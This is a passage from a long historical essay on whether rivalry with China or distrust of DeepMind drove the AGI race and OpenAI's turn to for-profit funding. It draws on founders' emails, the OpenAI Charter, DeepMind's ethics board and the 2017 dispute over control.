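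The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports part of this. If enmity is 1, raising the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. But only the lead over the nearest rival counts. Suppose OpenAI is nine months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and one month ahead of Google. If it spends six months on safety, it will still be ahead of China but five months behind Google. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works only if the American companies first stop racing one another, perhaps because the government makes them.

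*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the further problems that China might start a war to prevent an American monopoly and that such a monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner also assumed that an American government with a comfortable lead would choose to use it for safety.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan

Framing AI development as a rivalry with China became common in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol of South Korea at Go in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, in May 2017. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017).

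On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Quartz reported that it aimed to create an industry worth $150 billion.

Many people have linked the plan to AlphaGo. In a passage Asia Society published, Lee calls the victories China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race in 1957. South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* also says that Ke Jie's defeat spurred China into a state-directed effort to catch up.

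The evidence for the link is thinner than the number of reports suggests. Axios, Quartz and an article posted by CNAS (2017), a think tank in Washington, all rely on what two professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times, which was that the matches galvanised politicians. The professors were in a good position to know because they helped to shape the plan, but they are only two people.

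Ke Jie's defeat is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because he lost less than two months before the State Council issued it, and experts from across the bureaucracy had to draft it first. The match against Lee Sedol, sixteen months before the plan, is a more plausible trigger.

China also had other reasons to act. In *AI Policy and China*, published by the Stanford project DigiChina, the plan's translators disagree about what it meant. On one reading it is a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", and on another it is a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who drafted it. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) reports that AI conferences were already common in China's leading cities and that investors were meeting many chatbot start-ups. China would probably have adopted a similar plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps later or with more modest goals.

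Heads of state soon talked about AI in similar terms. On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. His remark is evidence of how leaders had begun to see AI, but Russia had no frontier laboratory that could have forced anyone in California to hurry.

### Musk's email of 21 July 2017

The day after China issued its plan, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about it to Brockman and Sutskever. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied "100% agreed" and proposed three steps. OpenAI would stay a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later become a "Government project", for which he put question marks in place of a date. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in December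 2024, with the lines after Brockman's list blacked out.

This seems to be the earliest published exchange in which OpenAI's founders treated China as a reason for anything they did, 19 months after the launch. Musk called China only "another" reason. On 12 July Sutskever had already told him that OpenAI would need large amounts of capital, and the memo compared OpenAI's computing power with that of Google, DeepMind and Facebook. On 13 July, a week before China issued its plan, Musk and Brockman discussed giving up the nonprofit structure.

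Musk also seems to have worried more that China would steal OpenAI's research than that it would outpace OpenAI. He expected China to obtain what OpenAI developed, which is a stronger reason to guard research and publish less of it than to hurry, because working faster would not prevent the theft.

Brockman's third step, "Government project", fits the China explanation better. If he expected governments to take over AGI eventually, he agreed with those who say states will not leave such a technology to private companies. But a government could also have offered OpenAI money or legal authority over other laboratories, so the phrase does not show that he was thinking mainly of China.

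### Looking for China before 2017

Altman wrote publicly about the dangers of AI before he wrote to Musk about Google. In a blog post from the first week of March 2015, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), he called on "the US government, and all other governments" to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Asking foreign governments to regulate makes little sense if he already saw them mainly as competitors, though he may have counted some of them among the bad guys. In May, he told Musk that the competitor he wanted to beat was Google.

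None of the published emails about OpenAI's founding seems to give China as a reason. How much this shows depends on whether an early email about China would have been published. OpenAI had some motive to release one, since it published the July 2017 exchange beside a statement that the United States must "remain the global leader in AI". But it chose those emails to prove that Musk wanted a for-profit company, and a 2015 email about China would not have helped prove that.

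An example with invented numbers shows how much the lack of any mention of China should count as evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China mattered to the founders. If it did, there might be a 40% chance that no published email would mention it, and if it did not, a 95% chance. Finding no mention should then lower the probability that China mattered from 50% to about 30%. The founders' many anxious messages about DeepMind are better evidence, because they show what the founders were worried about.

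### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and described in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

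Transformer repeats the story but takes it from the New Yorker, so the two reports do not confirm each other. The official who spoke of a sales pitch is anonymous and was guessing at Altman's motives. China did publish an ambitious plan that year, and Altman may have heard an exaggerated version of it. He needed billions of dollars, which may have made him more willing to believe a rumour that would help him raise the money.

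If the account is accurate, OpenAI was using the China framing to raise money by 2017, but that doesn't show that fear of China was why it wanted the money. Kanchwala also mentions a proposal within OpenAI to encourage countries such as China and Russia to bid against each other for its technology. Anyone who seriously favoured that idea cannot have been very afraid of a Chinese lead.

### How the framing spread

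Over the next eight years, companies and officials cited competition with China in support of many different policies. Transformer collects most of these examples:

| Date | Who cited China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Zuckerberg, testifying to the US Senate | No rules that would hold back innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | More military spending on AI and tighter export controls |
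| October 2022 | The Biden administration | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | A trillion-dollar expansion of computing power and energy supply |
| 2024 | Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill | No compulsory safety testing of powerful AI models |
| November 2024 | A congressional commission on relations with China | A programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI |
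| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration | Fewer regulations and wider sales of American AI |

Many of these people asked for things that would also have benefited them. Companies that agreed about the threat from China sometimes drew opposite conclusions. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Self-interest makes their statements weaker evidence about China, though it doesn't show that any of them was insincere.

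Early talk of a race with China was mostly about AI in general. Zuckerberg raised it while defending himself after a scandal over Facebook users' data, and defence companies raised it when they wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI. The idea of a race with China to AGI became influential in Washington only after ChatGPT's release, when senior officials in the Biden administration began to worry that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to build it a lasting advantage.

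If the race began with ChatGPT, the best evidence that rivalry with China was a cause is the export controls of October 2022, which the US government imposed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly motivated the Biden administration's strategy. But the controls were meant to slow China down and did not require OpenAI or Google to hurry. That October, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to beat Stability AI, a company based in London.

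### Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of an American race with China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China is not trying to win this one. He says the real race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American. The central passage appears in a note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

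Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority. The leaders want businesses to adopt AI so that the economy can rely less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

Transformer's evidence supports the same conclusion, although its author was writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh at the time and so is not an independent source. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would have to do. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its public offering, whereas Microsoft alone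 had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Critics can point out that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said their companies want AGI. According to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, at a fraction of the cost. An American company might reasonably feel pressed by such close followers even if the Chinese government cares more about factories. This is a good argument that China poses competition, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now and deny only that China is racing to AGI.

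China's intentions could also be secret, or could change. In its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording is cautious, and a secret national project would need so many chips and so much electricity that foreign governments would probably notice. Even Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing China, wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI. He was therefore worried about a future effort, which could not have started a race that was already under way.

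Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier written differently. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote that the rhetoric of a race "also reflects real shifts in strategy", and they included China's ambitious goals among their examples. But the two papers are compatible, because China can aim to lead the world in AI, as its 2017 plan says it does, without trying to be the first to build AGI.

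A more serious difficulty is that one side can race because it mistakenly fears the other is racing. If American laboratories hurried because they expected China to reach AGI first, China would be a cause of the race whatever its government was doing. To show that China was not a cause, Ó hÉigeartaigh needs his further claim that the companies use China to justify a race they are running for other reasons. The dates support that claim for the start of the race, since DeepMind and OpenAI were both hiring and spending well before their leaders are known to have mentioned China.

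He may blame companies too much for the story, since many of the officials and policy commentators who spread it had nothing to sell. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that these two groups have largely driven the talk of a cold war over AI because they see the technology as vital to national security.

### How the laboratories' results moved governments

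In the early years, laboratories seem to have influenced governments more than governments influenced them, although most accounts of a race between states assume the reverse. DeepMind built AlphaGo with Google's help, renting 5,000 processors from Google Brain, according to an estimate in Sutskever's July 2017 memo. AlphaGo's victories impressed Chinese politicians, who adopted a national plan, and the plan alarmed American defence circles and Musk. DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had set out to oppose, thus probably contributed to the Chinese plan that gave Musk "another reason to change course".

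OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, also made policymakers pay more attention to AI, and ChatGPT helped persuade Biden's officials that AGI might be close. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025 prompted new calls for deregulation in the United States. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety.

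The laboratories did not create the rivalry between the two countries, which also quarrelled over trade and Taiwan. Their governments would very likely have competed over AI without AlphaGo or ChatGPT, as Lee and the National Security Commission would expect. But they might have started later and thought of AI as one important industry among several. The laboratories contributed much more to the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest. Their founders were talking about AGI years before governments were.

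Once governments adopted this belief, they could make the race more dangerous themselves. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China might feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. A conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 offered a hint of this. It coincided with the release of Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

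## Whether DeepMind was the danger its rivals feared

OpenAI's founders made their plainest accusation against Hassabis in a September 2017 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Sutskever and Brockman were explaining why Musk should not have full control of the for-profit company they were planning. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we."

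DeepMind's rivals feared that Hassabis, or Google through him, would build AGI first and then have sole control of it. For this to happen, DeepMind would need a lead too large for anyone to close, and nobody inside or outside Google could have the power to overrule whoever was in charge.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote only that Hassabis "could" create a dictatorship, and in the same email they objected to any structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They objected to anyone holding that much power. Musk went further and claimed to know what DeepMind's leaders wanted, writing of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

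The milder accusation is hard to deny, because the head of any company that built AGI well before everyone else would have enormous power. But this would be just as true of Altman or Musk, so it gives no reason to prefer OpenAI. Only the stronger accusation singles out Hassabis, and it needs evidence about his intentions.

### One team or one ruler

Hassabis did hold a view that Musk could have had in mind. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, that Hassabis thought the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", a single organisation so far ahead that no rival could challenge it. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. He took the idea partly from the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and partly from the science-fiction hero Ender Wiggin, a gifted boy who trains on a secret space station.

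Hassabis and Musk each had a point about this plan. Hassabis saw it as cautious. A laboratory without rivals has no reason to rush its tests, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team on its own takes every precaution. Musk thought the plan looked like a monopoly, because a team without rivals has nobody to stop it if its leaders go wrong.

Much therefore depends on who would direct the team and decide what to do with its AI. The quoted passages don't specify this, although they describe where the scientists would work. If several governments had run the centre jointly, as they run the physics laboratory CERN, Musk would have had less to fear. But in 2015 the obvious host was DeepMind, which Google owned.

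Altman's first plan for OpenAI was surprisingly similar to Hassabis's plan. He also had a Manhattan Project in mind, and he and four others would have decided the hard cases. Musk saw a bid for monopoly in Hassabis's plan, and Hassabis could just as easily have seen one in Altman's.

There is little direct evidence that Hassabis wanted power for himself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. But OpenAI's founders had long believed this, so Kokotajlo may be repeating their view rather than confirming it. A reader commenting on *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Hassabis is a champion player of Diplomacy, a board game that people win by betraying their allies at the right moment. That is weak evidence of his intentions, as is his work on the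 computer game Evil Genius.

Hassabis told Mallaby that power was not "an interest in and of itself" for him. The Wire's *The people who are building AI don't know what they are doing* contrasts this remark with how he quietly pushed out his co-founder, Suleyman. That episode suggests Hassabis will fight for control of his own company, as many founders do, but it is much weaker evidence of what he would do with AGI.

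The most damaging stories about Hassabis are rumours passed on by Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and OpenAI. PC Gamer reports that on 16 February 2018 she told Musk there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She also relayed stories from Altman and others that some DeepMind employees used private Twitter messages because they thought Hassabis might be spying on their email, and that part of his inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones. Such fears would be strong evidence if they were real, because these people worked with him. But Digitpatrox, which quotes the messages, includes no confirmation from anyone at DeepMind, and Altman, one of Zilis's sources, had helped to found a competitor.

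Nando de Freitas worked at DeepMind for more than a decade and reported directly to Hassabis. In November 2024, after the OpenAI founders' emails became public, he called most of what they said about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). "We were simply scientists," he wrote. By then he was a vice-president at Microsoft AI, so he had no job at Google to protect, though he was defending ten years of his own work.

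His denial addresses only part of the charge, because scientists with the best intentions can still work for someone who will control what they make. De Freitas seems to have agreed, since he added that the people should decide about AI, not "a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists". That complaint applies to Google's founders as well as to Musk.

He also wrote that DeepMind had opened its laboratories to outsiders, "especially Elon", and that they had "abused our openness". This is modest evidence in DeepMind's favour, because Hassabis would have had good reason to keep Musk out if he had been planning to take over the world.

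### The ethics board

The ethics board that Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind in 2014 was supposed to have far more power than the first reports suggested. 9to5Google, summarising a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

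If this account is right, Hassabis had signed away the control that OpenAI's founders thought he wanted. He might still have kept some by choosing the board's members, and outsiders could not rule this out because DeepMind said so little about the board. The Guardian asked for details more than once. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped devise the race model, defended the silence. He said that the board was meant for long-term questions, so setting it up well probably mattered more than setting it up quickly. He could not think of another small group that had set up such a safeguard when a large company bought it. But because outsiders could not inspect the board, it could reassure only people who already trusted the company.

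Musk was one of the few outsiders who saw the board at work. Its only known meeting was at SpaceX, apparently in 2015, and the guests included Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk knew that DeepMind had accepted some oversight, and he helped found OpenAI anyway. He may have decided that the board was powerless, or distrusted Hassabis and Page too much for any board to change his mind.

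Hassabis had tried to win the trust of powerful outsiders by showing them his plans, but two of his guests went on to back OpenAI. Hoffman later helped lead the first investment in its for-profit arm. Hassabis felt that both guests had double-crossed him, and he was presumably reluctant to share his plans that way again.

### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders also tried to loosen Google's hold on the company. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

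The Verge identifies this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and notes that the Journal did not say what happened to the original one. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored various structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

This was a large retreat from the contract that 1843 described. The original board was meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, whereas most of the new reviewers worked for Google. The old contract may still be in force, but it would be a doubtful safeguard if nobody knew whether the board meant to apply it still existed.

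DeepMind's founders sought independence for much the same reason that OpenAI was created. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Hassabis was trying to make sure that Google alone would not control what DeepMind built. This makes it hard to see Hassabis as willingly serving Google's interests. It is weaker evidence that he didn't want power for himself, because a more independent DeepMind might also have given him more authority. Whether it would have depends on who would have governed it, and the quoted report doesn't include that information.

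The failure of the talks reflects much worse on Google. DeepMind's founders had asked for protection from Google before and after the sale, but Google's own executives ended up reviewing their work. OpenAI's founders were therefore right to think that good intentions at DeepMind could not guarantee what Google would do with AGI.

A recent dispute about military AI supports the same conclusion. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, although DeepMind's founders had asked for a ban on military use when they sold the company. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent the deal and resigned when he failed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he sent Hassabis a proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but that nothing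 came of it before Google signed. Turner adds that Google's contract had even weaker restrictions than OpenAI's.

Turner is a critic who left in protest. Hassabis may have objected to the deal in private. If he did, he failed to stop it, which suggests he has less power over Google's AI than Musk feared. If he didn't, the conditions he set in 2014 are weaker evidence of how he would use AGI now.

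PC Gamer asks whether Musk and his circle were worried about Hassabis's character or about Google owning AGI. Their messages rarely separate the two, but when Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, he was evidently willing to let Hassabis build AGI as long as Musk, rather than Page, owned the company. By early 2016 he was writing that DeepMind wanted to rule the world. The released emails contain no mention of anything Hassabis had done in the meantime to justify the change, although he had turned Musk down. On this evidence, the fear of Google was reasonable, but the personal charge against Hassabis was mostly speculation.

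### The Partnership on AI

Each side made public gestures that might have calmed the other. In 2016 DeepMind and several large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which companies and outside groups discuss how to develop AI responsibly. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that Hassabis had originally created the partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

Brockman made this remark while suggesting the head of the Partnership for OpenAI's board, because she "would bring a lot of outside credibility". He thought OpenAI could benefit from the Partnership's reputation, even though he attributed the Partnership's creation to rivalry. He offered no evidence of Hassabis's motive, but his suspicion is understandable. A company gives up little by joining a discussion group, so a laboratory that only wanted to look responsible would join as readily as a responsible one.

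### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In the same email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He wanted OpenAI to take a "better red than dead" view, a Cold War slogan of people who preferred living under communism to dying in a nuclear war. He wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". In the race model, this puts OpenAI's enmity below 1, since Brockman would have preferred a rival's safe AI to a disaster.

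OpenAI turned this attitude into a public promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. It warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Musk had replied "Sounds fine" to a draft Altman sent him a few days earlier.

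Such a promise could make a race safer. If the follower has promised to drop out and help, the leader can finish its tests without losing. But this works only if the leader believes the promise.

OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". For example, if OpenAI thought DeepMind was ahead and had a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, it would keep competing. If its estimate rose to 60% a year later, it should stop competing and offer help, provided it also considered DeepMind value-aligned and careful about safety.

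The Charter does not name anyone to make these judgements, so OpenAI would presumably make them itself. It would have to estimate the progress of a rival whose best work might be secret. Even OpenAI's founders had disagreed in early 2016 about how close anyone was to AGI. "Value-aligned" is even harder to judge, because the Charter does not define it, and a laboratory that wanted to keep racing could always find fault with its rival's values.

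DeepMind had particular reason to doubt that it would qualify. Less than seven months before the Charter came out, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they could hardly have considered his project value-aligned. Hassabis had not seen that email, but he knew that Musk opposed him, and he felt betrayed by OpenAI's founding. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so DeepMind could expect hard competition until AGI was close. There seems to be no published account of how DeepMind reacted to the promise, or of DeepMind making a similar one.

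In an assurance game, each side would go slowly if it could trust the other to do the same. Such promises from both laboratories might have helped in that situation if each could check the other's progress, but OpenAI offered only its own promise, with no way to check it.

The promise was also easier to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders, than the next year, when it created a for-profit arm. In a draft announcement of that arm, which Altman sent to Musk in March 2019, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors then received nothing. Investors had to sign an agreement that the Charter came first. In one way this agreement made the promise more believable, because OpenAI had warned the people who would lose money if it kept its word. But those investors now had a reason to argue that no rival was close enough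 or careful enough to qualify.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise to step aside as one of the company's safeguards against racing. On 26 April 2026, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit opened, Altman published *Our principles* (2026), a new statement of what guides OpenAI. It omits the promise, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself bound by the promise.

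Altman's views on monopoly had also shifted. He wrote on his blog that April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. Field reports that Musk had used the same image from Tolkien in November 2015, when he wanted a name for the laboratory that suggested the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman now wants to spread power by giving many people access to AGI, and does not present competition between providers as the alternative to concentrated power. By that standard, DeepMind would also have been acceptable if it had offered its AGI to everyone.

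In 2026 Hassabis proposed the outside judge that the Charter lacked, a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government. It would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and would have authority over any company that produces a frontier model. Altman and Microsoft's Nadella were among those who praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Such a body would let several laboratories compete under common rules, unlike a plan to gather the best scientists in one secluded place. Hassabis may have had commercial reasons for the proposal, since Google could bear the cost of such rules more easily than a start-up. Still, a man who hoped to control AGI alone would be unlikely to ask a government to supervise him. The proposal is better evidence of what he wants now than of what he wanted in 2015, when a single team under his leadership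 still seemed possible.

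## What drove OpenAI to seek billions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. By July 2019 it had a for-profit company, outside investors and $1 billion from Microsoft. If distrust drove this change, we would expect the founders to have argued that they needed capital to keep AGI out of dangerous hands. If commerce drove it, we would expect them to have talked about products, revenue or their own fortunes. If China drove it, we would expect them to have cited China before they decided.

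### The memo of 12 July 2017

In 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the work changed Sutskever's view of how much computing power mattered. In June, sixteen months after telling Musk that top people mattered more than massive clusters, he wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Large clusters had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, in a single experiment. As a result, a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete.

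On 12 July he sent Musk and Brockman a memo about what this meant for OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces it with some passages blacked out. He argued that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked fast enough computers. He also argued that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Hardware therefore limited what anyone could discover. He compared AI to particle physics, in which cleverness cannot make up for an accelerator that is too small.

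Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The expansion would cost up to $12 million in hardware, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI would ultimately require less than $10 billion in hardware. Donors could cover the first year, but they could hardly provide $10 billion, which is more than seventy times what the nonprofit ever raised.

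The memo also estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. By that estimate, Google Brain had nearly 170 times as many as OpenAI, and would still have 20 times as many after OpenAI's expansion. DeepMind, the laboratory Musk feared most, looked much less formidable. It allotted 50 GPUs to each researcher for exploratory work, and Sutskever had heard that its quotas ran out when Google Brain was busy. Since DeepMind was apparently short of chips itself, the threat in the memo is Google's wealth more than anything about Hassabis.

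Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go beyond catching up and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

He didn't mention a product, customers or revenue, which counts against the idea that OpenAI first wanted billions to sell something. But he also didn't say why it would be bad for Google to win. Someone could want to set the conditions for AGI because they distrusted Google or simply because they wanted to be first.

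The memo suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry. Sutskever expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If chip prices stayed the same, an experiment that cost $1 billion one year would cost $100 million the next year and $10 million the year after. A laboratory that didn't mind who built AGI first could wait two years and save 99% of the money. Sutskever instead wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year. He could have been hurrying out of fear or ambition, but the cost of computing alone cannot explain his hurry.

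### The struggle for control

The founders soon agreed that OpenAI should have a for-profit company. Musk and Brockman discussed it the day after the memo, and on 21 July Musk cited China as another reason to change course. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. That night Musk wrote that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever could not agree on who would own and run the company. That August, Altman discussed splitting the equity equally among the four, and Musk refused, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered Brockman's testimony. Local News Matters reports another proposal, in which Musk would have held a bare majority and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. Messages from early September describe Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. Brockman testified that Musk said he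 needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Musk also stopped his quarterly donations during the talks.

On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, of whom he would appoint four. In its summary of the dispute, OpenAI quotes only the first half of Musk's sentence about control and says he demanded absolute control, although it prints the whole email further down. Musk was asking for temporary control, and his co-founders had to judge whether he would later give it up.

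On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they did not think he would give up control of the company. They had been close to making a final commitment the day before. Now they argued that anyone who feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis should not create a company that let Musk control AGI. Musk had said that he did not want to control it, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

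They had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and noted that his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?"

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them "to create a startup". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

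### Fear and the wish for power

This quarrel is good evidence that Brockman and Sutskever took the danger of a dictatorship seriously. They risked losing their richest backer just when they thought OpenAI would need billions, which made DeepMind more likely to win. If they had feared Hassabis most, they would have accepted Musk's terms to beat DeepMind. They were afraid of anyone who might control AGI alone, and by September 2017 Musk was the more immediate threat.

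A more cynical view is that the founders talked about danger to hide their wish for money and power. The best evidence is Brockman's private journal. In a September 2017 entry, which the judge quoted and Fortune (2026) reported, he called the negotiations "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". After he and Altman assured Musk in November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

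OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk took these snippets out of context and had himself discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Neither point explains away Brockman's question about $1 billion. He wrote it for himself, so he had no reason to pretend to be greedier than he was.

But the letter of 20 September makes it hard to believe that the fear was only a pretext. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. By their own account, money had led them to keep quiet about the danger, not to invent one as the cynical view implies. Refusing Musk still served both motives, since it guarded against a possible dictatorship and spared Brockman a bad deal.

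The cynical view fits Musk and Altman better. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be a disaster and founded OpenAI to prevent one, but he stopped funding it when his co-founders would not give him control. He may have believed it would fail without him in charge. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes reporting that Altman secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would become chief executive in exchange for promising to resign under certain conditions.

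Even so, the founders could have both wanted power and distrusted their rivals. Someone who trusts nobody else with AGI has a good reason to want control of it, and wanting control makes it easy to find reasons to distrust everyone else. Because both motives lead to the same demand for control, the founders' letters and diaries are not enough to fully separate them.

### "Certain failure relative to Google"

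OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, but it needed money. Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. The founders considered selling digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering. Members of OpenAI's safety team worried about the sale's unintended effects, and Musk rejected the idea on 31 January 2018 because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

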